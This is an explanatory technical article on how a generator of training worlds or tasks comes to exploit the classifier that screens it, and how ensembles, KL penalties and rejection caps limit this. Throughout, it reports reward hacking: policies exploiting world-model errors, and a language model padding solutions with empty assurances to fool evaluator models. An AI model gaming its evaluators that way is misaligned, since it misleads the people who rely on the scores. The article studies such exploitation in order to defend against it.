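# Keeping a generator of training worlds from exploiting the classifier that screens it: ensembles, hidden screens, KL penalties and rejection caps

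## How a generator comes to exploit the classifier that screens it

A world model is a learned model that predicts how an environment changes, usually in response to an agent's actions. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) defines it by function rather than architecture: it uses past observations and a candidate sequence of actions to predict how the parts of the environment that matter for the task may evolve. The prediction can be video, a compressed internal state, or expected rewards alone. An agent that can step through such predictions repeatedly can use the world model as a learned simulator and practise without wear on a physical robot. Similarly, language models can write programming tasks, with tests, for software agents to train on.

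The *generator* is a learned model that produces worlds, tasks or trajectories for training an agent. It produces them much faster than people can review them, so a developer may use a classifier, the *screen*, to accept or reject each one before the agent trains on it. A world is *sound* if it is fit for training and *faulty* if it is not, regardless of whether the screen accepts it. When somebody tunes or selects the generator to pass the screen, it produces more of the faulty worlds that the screen wrongly accepts. *Exploitation* is the resulting rise in the share of faulty worlds among the accepted ones.

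### From generator to screen to agent

The generator proposes a world, the screen scores it, and the agent trains on whatever the screen accepts. *Towards Adaptive Environment Generation for Training Embodied Agents* (2026) describes a version of this loop for agents that navigate to objects in simulated scenes. A language model uses an analysis of the agent's last trajectory to move or rotate objects in ways meant to challenge the agent. The agent retrains on the altered scene, and the loop repeats. The scene is stored as a structured description, so a separate module can screen it by checking that objects do not overlap and that the task remains solvable.

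Some screens give a graded score instead of a yes or no. *HaWMPO* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a robot policy inside a video world model that produces eight frames at a time. A second network scores each chunk of frames for unreliability, and the training procedure shrinks the agent's reward as that score rises, so a dubious chunk stays in training but counts for less.

*MiraBench* (2026), a benchmark for robot world models, contains a good example of a faulty world. The instruction to the video model Wan2.2 described a humanoid robot that grasps a milk carton, tries to lift it and fails, but in the generated video the robot lifts the carton cleanly. An agent that trained on this world would be credited with success for a grasp that fails in reality. Every object keeps its shape, so a screen that looks for melting or vanishing objects would not reject the video. *MiraBench* attributes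 the error to training data in which most manipulations succeed, so the model produced the common outcome instead of the prescribed one. A similar fault in software is a task whose tests already pass before the agent changes any code.

A *blind spot* is a kind of faulty world that the screen usually accepts. Some of the faults that could become blind spots are predictable. In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) trained a world model on video from 200 simulated control tasks and sorted its failures. The model redrew an unfamiliar maze with the walls of a familiar one, produced futures that did not reflect the agent's action, and let a ball teleport back into play after a goal. All these failures clustered where training data was sparse. A screen trained on similar data may well be weak in the same places, though Hansen and Wang did not test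 one. Their detectors, which used signals from inside the world model, tracked its errors well.

### Three sources of selection pressure

A developer can reward the generator for passing the screen. In *Socratic-SWE* (2026), a language model writes software-repair tasks for a coding agent, and a task counts as valid only if it passes every stage of a check, from correct syntax to tests that tell broken code from repaired code. The generator's reward is the product of two factors. One is zero for an invalid task, so only valid tasks can receive any reward. The other measures how well the task's effect on the coding agent agrees with that of a trusted set of validation tasks.

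Training relies this heavily on the screen because the alternatives take more compute. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) describes the problem for generators of mathematics, code-puzzle and software tasks. A quick check can establish that a task is well formed and gradable, but finding out whether it is useful requires running a solver on it repeatedly and counting the successes. The paper's method is designed to avoid those runs inside the training loop, so the reward must come from a signal that takes less compute, and reinforcement learning pushes the generator to exploit any errors in that signal.

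Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward as an Agent for Embodied World Models*, come closest to observing this directly. They trained video world models by reinforcement learning on two general-purpose video scorers, then compared the generated videos with their scores. The high-scoring videos included some in which blur or shadow hid physical defects, some with little or no motion, some with simplified backgrounds, and some that matched the prompt superficially but broke physical laws. One clip with hidden defects scored 0.79 out of 1 for visual quality. Li and colleagues describe individual cases but do not report how the share of faulty videos changed during training, so the study doesn't show how fast such videos spread. The rewards mostly fluctuated within a narrow range.

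Pressure to exploit the classifier can also arise without a reward, when a developer retrains the generator on its own accepted worlds, because the generator then learns from whatever the screen let through. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) works out the long-run result for linear regression, a setting simple enough for proofs. Repeated retraining on approved samples pulls the estimate toward the answer built into the verifier. That answer is the truth if the verifier is unbiased, but with a slightly biased verifier the estimate can improve at first and later stall or get worse. Linear regression is very different from video generation, but the running example below follows the same pattern.

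The remaining source is selection by the developer, who may draw *n* candidate worlds and keep the one with the highest score (*best-of-n* selection), or compare several saved versions of the generator (checkpoints) and keep the one that passes most often. *Learn from What We HAVE* (2025), which uses a verifier to pick among a robot's candidate actions, proves for a simple case that selection helps whenever the verifier is right more than half the time. In its simulation, where 20% of candidates were good and the verifier was right 90% of the time, ten samples were enough to raise accuracy almost threefold. The simple case assumes that the verifier is equally accurate on good and bad candidates. That assumption fails when the screen has a blind spot, because the screen may be right 90% of the time overall and still be wrong almost every time on one kind of world.

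The generator doesn't have to intend to deceive the screen, or represent it at all, for any of this to happen. Reinforcement learning raises the probability of outputs that scored well. Retraining fits the generator to a set of worlds from which the screen has removed some kinds more often than others. When a developer picks a checkpoint, the generator's weights don't change. A faulty world that passes the screen spreads regardless of why it passed.

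### KL divergence

*Selection pressure* means how far tuning or selection has moved the distribution of worlds from the original generator's. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Take a world from the new generator and ask how many times likelier the new generator was to produce it than the original was. Take the logarithm of that ratio, and average over the new generator's worlds. With *P* for the new distribution and *Q* for the original:

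D_KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) · ln [ P(x) / Q(x) ]

The sum runs over all possible worlds *x*, and using the natural logarithm gives the result in nats. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. If a generator restricts itself to one tenth of its original output and keeps the proportions within that tenth, the divergence is ln 10, or about 2.3 nats. The divergence does not measure whether the change improved the generator's output.

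### A running example

Suppose 80% of a generator's worlds are sound, 18% are obviously faulty and 2% are faulty but fall in the screen's blind spot. The screen accepts 90% of the sound worlds, 5% of the obviously faulty ones and 99% of those in the blind spot. These numbers are invented, but a faulty share of one fifth is plausible. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) cites an audit that found 323 of 1,968 terminal tasks hackable, about 16%, and another in which OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks in the programming benchmark SWE-Bench Pro were broken. Both audits covered existing collections of tasks, not a generator's raw output.

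Out of every 1,000 worlds, the screen accepts 720 sound ones, 9 obviously faulty ones and about 20 from the blind spot. It therefore accepts 74.9% of worlds and discards the other 25.1%, which is its *rejection rate*. On a single pass the screen works well, cutting the faulty share from 20% of generated worlds to 3.8% of accepted ones. The *yield*, the number of accepted sound worlds per world generated, is 0.72.

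Suppose the developer repeatedly retrains the generator on its accepted worlds, with the same screen and no fresh data, and each retraining reproduces the accepted mixture exactly. Before rescaling, each round multiplies the number of sound worlds by 0.90 and the number of blind-spot worlds by 0.99. The ratio of blind-spot to sound worlds starts at 0.02 / 0.80 = 0.025 and grows by a factor of 0.99 / 0.90 = 1.1 per round, so after *k* rounds it is 0.025 × 1.1^k.

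| Rounds of retraining | Blind-spot worlds per sound world | Share of worlds accepted | Faulty share of accepted worlds | Yield | KL from original (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.025 | 74.9% | 3.8% | 0.72 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.028 | 89.2% | 3.0% | 0.87 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 0.040 | 90.3% | 4.2% | 0.87 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 0.17 | 91.3% | 15.6% | 0.77 | 0.34 |
| 50 | 2.9 | 96.7% | 76.4% | 0.23 | 2.4 |

In the first round, obviously faulty worlds almost disappear, yield rises, and the faulty share of accepted worlds falls to 3.0%. That share exceeds its starting level only after the fourth round, so a developer who audited only the first two or three rounds would have recorded an improvement. The pass rate rises throughout, so a developer who used it to choose among these checkpoints would take the one from round 50, where three in four accepted worlds are faulty.

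Removing every obviously faulty world, and changing nothing else, would raise the KL divergence from the original generator to about 0.2 nats. This accounts for nearly all the movement in the KL column in the first five rounds, and the later movement is drift into the blind spot. A generator that made only blind-spot worlds would be ln 50, or 3.9 nats, from the original, so even rare kinds of world are not very far away on this scale.

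The generator drifts toward the blind spot only if blind-spot worlds pass the screen more often than sound worlds do. Even if the screen accepted 85% of blind-spot worlds, instead of 99%, the ratio of blind-spot to sound worlds would fall to 0.94 of its value each round, and retraining would slowly remove the blind-spot worlds. At 91% the ratio would grow, but only from 0.025 to 0.043 in fifty rounds. Because no acceptance rate can exceed 100%, the rate for sound worlds also limits the drift in any one round, which is the idea behind caps on rejection. If the generator is rewarded only for passing, the highest-scoring generator makes only the kind of world that passes most often, which here is the blind-spot kind.

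The cases in Li and colleagues suggest how a faulty world can pass more often than a sound one. A screen has many places to find an apparent defect in a sound world with contact, clutter and fast motion, but few in a faulty world that is nearly static and has a plain background. How common such blind spots are has to be measured directly, because the screen's average accuracy doesn't show it.

### Agents do exploit errors in learned worlds

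Faults that the classifier accepts matter more if they harm the agents trained on them. Recent work in robot learning offers evidence on this, though there the agent exploits the world model, and the generator may stay fixed throughout.

The errors a generator could exploit are large and mostly point toward success. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) altered successful robot demonstrations in the simulated benchmark LIBERO, ran the altered actions to see which ones failed, and used a released world model to assign values to them. On one suite of tasks, the model gave success-like values to 79% of 484 verified failures and ranked successes above failures no better than chance. On a suite of longer tasks, however, the same model rated almost every success as a failure. *DreamTrue* (2026) also found the optimistic error when it used world models to estimate how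 often robot policies succeed. The baseline model showed completed tasks after failed grasps, and its estimated success rates differed from the true rates by 12.9 percentage points on average.

An agent trained in a learned world model can gain reward by exploiting the model's mistakes. In *PlayWorld*, Yin, Mei and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a robot policy inside two world models, one built from human demonstrations and one from a robot's unsupervised play. The demonstration-based model's most common error was to hallucinate success. The policy learned to exploit failures that this model misread as successes, and its success rate on the real robot fell. The play-based model's training data included many more failed grasps, slips and collisions, and fine-tuning in that model improved real-world success. The comparison covers only two tasks, so it shows that the effect can occur but not how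 common it is.

Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *WoVR*, recorded a milder form. During training, the policy's success rate inside the world model could keep rising while its success in the evaluation environment lagged behind. The two curves came closer together after they updated the world model on 1,000 trajectories from the improved policy. Using the same number of extra trajectories from the *old* policy instead gave an average success rate of 77.5%, against 82.5% with the improved policy's. This suggests that the mismatch arose partly because training had carried the policy into situations the world model had not learned. An agent can still learn a good deal in an exploitable world, as the full method raised average success from 40.5% to 69.5% across four suites.

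The problem is older than video models. Wang and colleagues write that earlier researchers in model-based reinforcement learning limited it by keeping imagined trajectories short or by training with pessimistic objectives.

### Why the evidence comes from reward models and monitors

These robot studies show that faulty worlds do damage, but they do not measure how quickly a generator finds the gaps in a screen or how much a given defence slows it down. Two related settings provide better evidence on those questions.

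A reward model is a learned model that scores another model's outputs, typically a language model's answers, in place of a human judge. Researchers train the language model to raise this *proxy score*, hold back a better *gold score* to represent true quality, and can then compare the two as KL divergence grows. A monitor has a related role during an agent's training. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), the monitor is a language model that rates from 0 to 10 how strongly an agent's response manipulates the evaluation instead of doing the task. Gold scores are easy to get for short answers, but for generated worlds somebody has to inspect each world, or run an agent in it and compare the outcome with reality.

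There is also a formal reason to think the borrowing is legitimate. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a world model exploitable when it ranks one policy above another but the true ranking is the reverse. Reward hacking is defined the same way, with two reward functions in place of two models of the environment. The paper proves that every case of world-model exploitation can be rewritten as a case of reward hacking, but not the reverse. It also finds that when the set of policies is finite, mild conditions guarantee that some informative proxy reward cannot be hacked, while similar conditions do not guarantee an informative world model that cannot be exploited.

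That asymmetry is a reason for caution when applying results from reward models to agents inside learned worlds. It matters less for the generator and its screen. The screen's verdict is the generator's proxy reward and the soundness of the world is the true reward, so a generator that exploits its screen is reward hacking in the ordinary sense. But a screen often returns a yes or no instead of the graded score a reward model gives, and some faults in a world appear only once an agent acts in it. An effect measured on reward models is therefore more likely to have the same direction in generated worlds than the same size.

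## Classifier ensembles and the errors their members share

A developer who doesn't trust one classifier can train several and combine their outputs. The generator then has to produce worlds that fool the combination, which is harder when the classifiers err on different worlds. A *shared error* is a mistake that all members of the ensemble make on the same world. The extra classifiers don't help against shared errors, so the protection depends mainly on how rare those errors are. Most of the measurements below come from reward models and from language models that act as judges. One comes from language models answering multiple-choice questions, and none comes from a screen for generated worlds.

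### Combination rules

Suppose *J* classifiers give a world *x* the scores r_1(x), …, r_J(x). Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of turning such scores into one:

Mean: R(x) = r̄(x) = (1/J) Σ r_j(x)

Minimum, or worst case: R(x) = min_j r_j(x)

Mean minus variance: R(x) = r̄(x) − λ · (1/J) Σ [r_j(x) − r̄(x)]²

The developer chooses λ, which sets how much disagreement lowers the score. For a screen that only accepts or rejects, the counterpart of the minimum is unanimity. With a_j(x) = 1 if classifier *j* accepts the world and 0 if it rejects it:

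Unanimity: A(x) = a_1(x) · a_2(x) · … · a_J(x)

A small invented case shows which mistakes each rule stops. Five classifiers score a world, and λ is 0.5.

| True score | Scores given | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | One gives 10, four give 0 | 2 | 0 | −6 |
| 0 | One gives 1, four give 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.12 |
| 0 | All five give 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | One gives 0, four give 10 | 8 | 0 | 0 |

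The mean dilutes one member's mistake without removing it, so a generator tuned on the mean can still gain by pushing that member's score higher. The minimum removes the mistake, provided at least one member does not overrate the world. With these settings, the variance penalty makes a lone overestimate lower the combined score if it is above 2.5, but a smaller one still raises the score. None of the rules helps when all five members overrate the world.

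The last row of the table shows the drawback of the two conservative rules, which give a sound world no credit because one classifier underrates it. Under unanimity, as under the minimum, a single rejection is enough to discard a world, whether that rejection is correct or mistaken. A screen with graded scores can also discard any world on which its members disagree.

Taking the minimum of the members' scores only makes sense if the scores share a scale. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that a reward model trained on pairwise comparisons learns only the differences between answers to the same prompt. Each member's scores for a prompt may therefore be offset by a different constant, and the lowest score may come from the member with the lowest constant. Eisenstein and colleagues fixed this with a training term that pulls the sum of the two scores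 in each pair toward zero.

### Ensembles that differ only in their random seed

Coste and colleagues tested the three rules on language models. A reward model with 7 billion parameters supplied the gold score and labeled the training data for much smaller proxy reward models by marking the better of two answers. Each ensemble had five proxies that started from the same pretrained model and saw the same data. They differed only in the random seed for fine-tuning, which set the starting weights of the output layer and the order of the data. In the harder version of the experiment, Coste and colleagues flipped 25% of the labels at random to imitate the rate at which human annotators disagree.

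Coste and colleagues first tested the ensembles with best-of-*n* selection, using up to 12,500 candidates per prompt. Best-of-*n* selection produces a KL divergence of about ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is 8.4 nats for *n* = 12,500. That is more than twice the 3.9 nats between the running example's original generator and one that makes only blind-spot worlds. With the minimum or the variance penalty, they saw no overoptimisation, meaning that the gold score never fell while the proxy score kept rising. With the mean, it did fall when the labels were noisy. All three rules beat the average single reward model, improving the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones.

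Reinforcement learning was a harder test. Coste and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm for tuning language models, and the two conservative rules reduced overoptimisation without eliminating it. A small KL penalty did the rest. Such a penalty replaces the reward R(q, a) for answer *a* to prompt *q* with

R(q, a) − β · ln [ π(a|q) / π₀(a|q) ]

Here π and π₀ are the probabilities that the tuned and original models assign to the answer, and β is the penalty's weight. With either conservative rule, β = 0.01 prevented overoptimisation without notably reducing performance. A single reward model needed a penalty weight twenty times as large (β = 0.2) and reached a considerably lower gold score.

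When PPO maximised the ensemble's mean score under noisy labels, the variance among the members' scores grew about 2.5-fold during training. Under the variance penalty, it grew by only about 20%. This supports the explanation that the model tuned on the mean was moving toward answers that some members overrated and others did not, and that the penalty lowered the reward for such answers.

However, the set-up favours ensembles in one respect. The labels came from the gold model, so their only errors were random flips, which favour no particular kind of answer. People who label generated worlds could make systematic mistakes, such as overlooking grasps that ought to slip, and every classifier trained on their labels would then learn the same mistakes.

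### Failures that every member rewards

Eisenstein and colleagues, at Google, trained reward models for three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and writing summaries that stay factually consistent with the source. They used human preference data for two of the tasks, and they varied the pretraining of their ensemble members as well as the fine-tuning. They pretrained five versions of the language model T5 from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which controlled the starting weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each version five times for each task, which gave 25 reward models per task and size.

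The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out data from the training distribution. But when selecting from 16 answers, two models from different pretraining runs picked different ones more than half the time, on both summarisation and assistance. Models from the same pretraining run gave each other's picks higher scores than models from different runs did, which suggests that they shared the errors behind those picks.

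In best-of-*n* selection of Reddit summaries with the largest reward models, the summaries chosen by an ensemble with different pretraining seeds beat the untuned model's in 90% of comparisons, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble with different fine-tuning seeds and 85.3% for the average single model. Under reinforcement learning, the gold score sometimes fell while the training objective rose. This happened most often with single reward models, in many cases with fine-tuning ensembles, and rarely with pretraining ensembles. The combination rule mattered less than in Coste and colleagues' experiments, as the mean was usually the best rule or close to it.

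Some failures survived in every ensemble:

- **Assistance:** About 8% of the answers in the preference data were in list form, whether annotators preferred or rejected them. After training against the ensemble, the share was roughly 50%.
- **Reddit summaries:** Length doubled, and so did the overlap with the post, measured as the longest run of characters that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed.
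- **Factual consistency:** Summaries grew shorter and dropped numbers, because a summary that claims less is easier to keep consistent.

These are blind spots in the sense used here, and optimisation found them even though no single member determined the score. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest this happens because ensembles tend to show uncertainty near the boundary between good and bad outputs, while training can move the language model far from that boundary, into regions where the members had little training data and all extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

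The experiment also showed that the gold score can share the ensemble's errors. The main evaluator was a larger T5 model fine-tuned on the same preference data as the ensemble. When Eisenstein and colleagues used a different language model that was not trained on those data, they found more reward hacking. A developer who audits a screen with a larger classifier trained on the same labels could underestimate exploitation for the same reason.

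### The effective size of an ensemble

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much of an ensemble's protection survives when its members' errors are correlated. They write each member's score as

r_j(x) = q(x) + b_j + e_j(x)

where *q* is true quality, b_j is a constant offset and e_j is an error that varies between candidates. Suppose that each error has variance σ² and that the average correlation between two members' errors is ρ. The variance of the mean error is the sum of *J* variances and *J*(*J* − 1) covariances, divided by *J*²:

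Var(ē) = [ Jσ² + J(J − 1)ρσ² ] / J² = σ² · [ 1 + (J − 1)ρ ] / J

With independent errors this would be σ²/*J*. The correlated ensemble therefore averages out error only as well as a smaller, independent one, of *effective size*

J_eff = J / [ 1 + (J − 1)ρ ]

For five members with a correlation ρ of 0.6, the effective size is 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.6) = 5 / 3.4, or about 1.5 members. Adding more members with the same correlation barely helps, because the effective size cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is 1.67 here.

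Variance describes a typical candidate, but selection looks for the candidate with the most flattering error. Suppose the developer draws *K* candidates and keeps the one with the highest mean score, and suppose the mean errors have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance *v*. The chance that one candidate's error exceeds *t* is then at most exp(−t²/2v), and the chance that at least one of *K* errors does is at most *K* times that. This product drops below one only when *t* passes √(2v ln K). By a closely related argument, Afrin and Shihab prove that the winner's score exceeds its true quality, on average, by no more than

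b̄ + √(2v ln K)

where b̄ is the average offset. For normally distributed errors, *v* is σ²/J_eff. The bound rises slowly, since squaring the number of candidates multiplies the square-root term by only about 1.4, but it never levels off.

With σ = 1, no offset and 100 candidates, the bound is 3.03 for one classifier and 1.36 for five independent ones. If the five classifiers' errors have a correlation of 0.6, the bound is 2.50, a reduction of 18% instead of 55%. Screening about 870 candidates with those five would raise it back to 3.03. These figures are upper limits on the overstatement, so the actual overstatement may be smaller. A second bound, twice as large, limits how much worse the winner can be than the best candidate in the batch.

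The guarantee covers selection from a fixed generator and adaptive search, provided the errors stay within the assumed range at each step. Afrin and Shihab do not claim it for a policy that trains against the ensemble, because the errors can then leave that range. That case matters most for a tuned generator, which can move toward worlds where the members' errors are larger or more alike than at the start.

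*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if a proxy reward is close enough to the true reward on the original model's outputs, gains on the proxy carry over to the true reward. It also derives how quickly the average of several reward models converges when the models come from, for example, repeated training runs. Adding runs brings the ensemble closer to what the training procedure produces on average, which cancels errors specific to individual runs but leaves any bias that all the runs share.

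### Members' scores cannot reveal a shared error

Disagreement among members is a poor warning of the error left after averaging, because it measures the part that averaging already removes. If the offsets are equal, the expected variance of the members' scores around their mean is σ²(1 − ρ)(*J* − 1)/*J*. For five members and a correlation of 0.6, that is 0.32σ², and the error left in the mean is 0.68σ². The two quantities always add up to σ², so a higher correlation reduces disagreement and increases the remaining error by the same amount.

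Afrin and Shihab also prove that no cleverer statistic can fix this. Take any function h(x) that averages zero over the candidates. Now compare two cases. In the first, true quality is *q* and the members' errors are e_j. In the second, true quality is *q* + *h* and every member's error is e_j − *h*. The score in the second case is

(q + h) + b_j + (e_j − h) = q + b_j + e_j

which is the score in the first case. The mean, the minimum, the variance and anything else computed from the scores are identical, though the shared error is not.

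Suppose five classifiers all give high scores to nearly motionless videos. Such videos may be good training worlds, or all five classifiers may overrate them. The scores would be the same either way, so the developer has to look for evidence outside the ensemble, for instance by inspecting some of the worlds or comparing an agent's results in them with its results in the real world.

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) reports this problem in a language model trained on grade-school mathematics. The reward was the log-probability that an evaluator model answered "Yes" when asked whether a solution was correct. When the model evaluated itself, accuracy passed 90%, but with much longer training, accuracy dropped sharply while the reward kept rising. The solutions filled up with empty assurances that the answer had to be right.

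Next they averaged the log-probabilities of four evaluators from different model families. This is stricter than averaging the probabilities, because a log-probability falls steeply as the probability nears zero, so one firm "No" can outweigh several other evaluators' answers. The reward curve became smoother, but the same late collapse followed. The model had found formulaic reasoning that most of the evaluators accepted.

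A small amount of outside information worked much better than the extra evaluators. When Rentschler and Roberts included the true answer in 10% of the evaluation prompts, accuracy stayed stable, and with 1% it declined only slightly. But arithmetic problems have known answers, and establishing the truth about a generated world takes far more work.

The reference used to audit an ensemble can also be wrong. Afrin and Shihab show that independent noise in a single reference score looks exactly like an error shared by the whole ensemble, so an audit against one stronger judge can overstate how much error the members share. Two references with independent errors would cancel the noise, but such a pair is hard to find. Afrin and Shihab compared two held-out reward models from different families and found that the models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on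 open-ended prompts.

### How correlated the errors of real judges are

Whether an ensemble is worth having depends on the correlation ρ, which is high for language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, where random guessing among the wrong answers would give 33%. Models from the same company had more similar errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Upgrading every member of an ensemble may therefore make their errors more similar as well as making each member more accurate.

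*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how shared errors affect a panel of classifiers. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, on 1,000 items that each had labels from 100 people. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39, which gave the panel an effective size of 2.2 independent judges. Majority voting was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94% by majority vote.

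In Kohli's data, all nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items and were right on 90.9% of those. If their errors were independent, they would have been right on 99.99%. All nine were wrong on 51 items, where independence would give fewer than one. People also disagree on these items, which are hard, so the rates would differ for an accept/reject screen that mostly sees clear cases. Even so, a developer would be badly mistaken to treat acceptance by all nine classifiers as near-certain to be correct.

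*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) included newer models among its judges, which picked the better of two responses. The main panel combined five small open-weight models, each with two prompt styles. The paper also tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 together. These three models come from different companies and were each 91–93% accurate, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

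| Panel | Members | Average correlation of errors | Effective size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli: seven model families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues: open-weight models | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues: six frontier and five open-weight judges | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |

The mixed panel has the largest effective size because its strong and weak models shared few errors. On the same comparisons, however, its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, against 93.3% for the three frontier models. Effective size measures how much error averaging removes, so a panel that starts with more error can still be less accurate after averaging.

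Easier ways of varying an ensemble's members do little to reduce the errors they share. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 in juries drawn only from the Qwen3 model family and 0.66 to 0.71 in those drawn only from the MiniMax family. Mixing families under a shared prompt did not make the errors independent. Hossain and colleagues trained two judges that differed only in their random seed, much like the members of Coste and colleagues' ensembles. Adding the second judge raised the panel's effective size by only 0.11.

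A low average correlation doesn't prove that an ensemble is safe. To simulate a weakness confined to part of a panel, Hossain and colleagues reversed the correct labels on comparisons where several judges with a strong bias toward one answer position already backed the wrong response. As they raised the reversed share to 20%, the correlation among the judges' votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07 and the effective size computed from those votes rose from 3.4 to 6.0, but the accuracy of the verdicts with the strongest majorities fell to 79%. An average over all worlds can hide a blind spot that covers 2% of them, so the useful measurement is how often the members accept the same *faulty* worlds.

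Better combination rules recover little of the accuracy lost to correlated errors. In Kohli's tests, established methods that weight judges by their reliability closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting, even with access to the correct labels. Afrin and Shihab compared six rules on mathematics problems, using five reward models and up to 32 candidate answers, and no rule reliably selected better answers than the plain mean. Ensembling itself helped, since the selected answers were correct 2.8 percentage points more often with five members than with one, and their quality was overstated less. The model that wrote the answers solved only about 3% of the problems, which left little room for any of the six rules to outperform the others.

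### A second classifier in the running example

The running example's screen accepts 90% of sound worlds, 5% of obviously faulty ones and 99% of those in its blind spot. Suppose a second classifier has the same rates on sound and obviously faulty worlds and errs independently of the first, and a world passes only if both accept it. Sound worlds then pass 0.90 × 0.90 = 81% of the time and obviously faulty ones 0.25% of the time. Whether the pair stops worlds in the first classifier's blind spot depends on how often the second classifier accepts them.

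If the second classifier accepts only 20% of blind-spot worlds, then out of every 1,000 generated worlds the pair accepts 648 sound ones, about 4 from the blind spot and fewer than one that is obviously faulty. The faulty share of accepted worlds falls from 3.8% to 0.7%, and the overall acceptance rate falls from 74.9% to 65.2%. Repeatedly retraining the generator on accepted worlds would now remove blind-spot worlds from its output, because each round multiplies the ratio of blind-spot to sound worlds by 0.198 / 0.81, or 0.24.

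If the second classifier has the same blind spot and accepts 99% of the worlds in it, the faulty share falls only from 3.8% to 3.0%. Almost all of that drop comes from obviously faulty worlds, which retraining would have removed anyway. The generator also drifts toward the blind spot twice as fast, going as far in 25 rounds as it did in 50 with a single classifier. This is because the pair discards more sound worlds but hardly any more from the blind spot, so each round multiplies the ratio of blind-spot to sound worlds by 0.98 / 0.81 = 1.21, which is the square of the earlier 1.10.

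| Screen | Share of worlds accepted | Faulty share of accepted worlds | Yield | Drift factor per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier | 74.9% | 3.8% | 0.72 | 1.10 |
| Two, unanimous, second accepts 20% of the blind spot | 65.2% | 0.7% | 0.65 | 0.24 |
| Two, unanimous, same blind spot | 66.8% | 3.0% | 0.65 | 1.21 |
| Five, unanimous, same blind spot | 49.1% | 3.9% | 0.47 | 1.61 |
| Three, majority vote, same blind spot | 79.9% | 2.7% | 0.78 | 1.03 |

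In this example, a second classifier slows the drift only if it accepts blind-spot worlds less often than sound ones. It reverses the drift if it accepts fewer than about 82% of blind-spot worlds, so it can miss most of them and still be good enough. Requiring five classifiers with the same blind spot to all accept a world does worse than a single classifier on every measure in the table. It discards half of all worlds and leaves the faulty share where it started.

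When all three classifiers share a blind spot, a majority vote is better than requiring unanimity, because it still accepts a sound world that one member wrongly rejects. When only one member has the blind spot, unanimity is better. If the other two each independently accept 20% of blind-spot worlds, a majority vote lets through 36% of them and unanimity lets through 4%. Choosing between the rules therefore requires knowing whether the members share the blind spot, which can't be determined from their verdicts.

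Assuming that classifiers err independently on sound worlds gives a pessimistic estimate of yield. If two classifiers wrongly rejected exactly the same sound worlds, the yield would stay at 0.72, and if they also shared the blind spot, adding the second would change almost nothing. An ensemble does harm when its members make different mistakes on sound worlds but the same mistakes on faulty ones. This could easily happen, because random differences in training would affect how members classify borderline sound worlds, while a gap in the shared training data would affect every member.

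### Compute cost and cheaper variants

An ensemble of *J* separate classifiers takes up to *J* times the compute of one. Requiring unanimity reduces this, because the second classifier needs to run only on worlds that the first accepted. In the running example, this means 1.75 classifier runs per world instead of 2. Unanimity also loses some sound worlds, so the developer has to generate about 11% more worlds to end up with the same number of accepted sound ones. If the generator produces long videos, generating the extra worlds may take more compute than the extra classifier runs.

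The cost of training an ensemble depends on how its members are made to differ. Coste and colleagues only had to fine-tune several copies of an existing model, and they found that adding a fourth member helped noticeably but adding a fifth helped little. The more diverse ensembles in Eisenstein and colleagues' study required a separate pretraining run for each member, which few developers could afford at the size of current models.

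Putting several output heads on one model takes less memory and training time than training several full models. Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, put three linear output layers on a shared language model and used the lowest of the three scores as the reward. Under PPO, this reached gold scores similar to those from three full reward models. But the heads all use the same internal features, so none of them has access to anything those features fail to represent. Given what Eisenstein and colleagues found about shared pretraining, heads are a reasonable way to average out noise from fine-tuning, but they do little to correct errors that come from the shared features.

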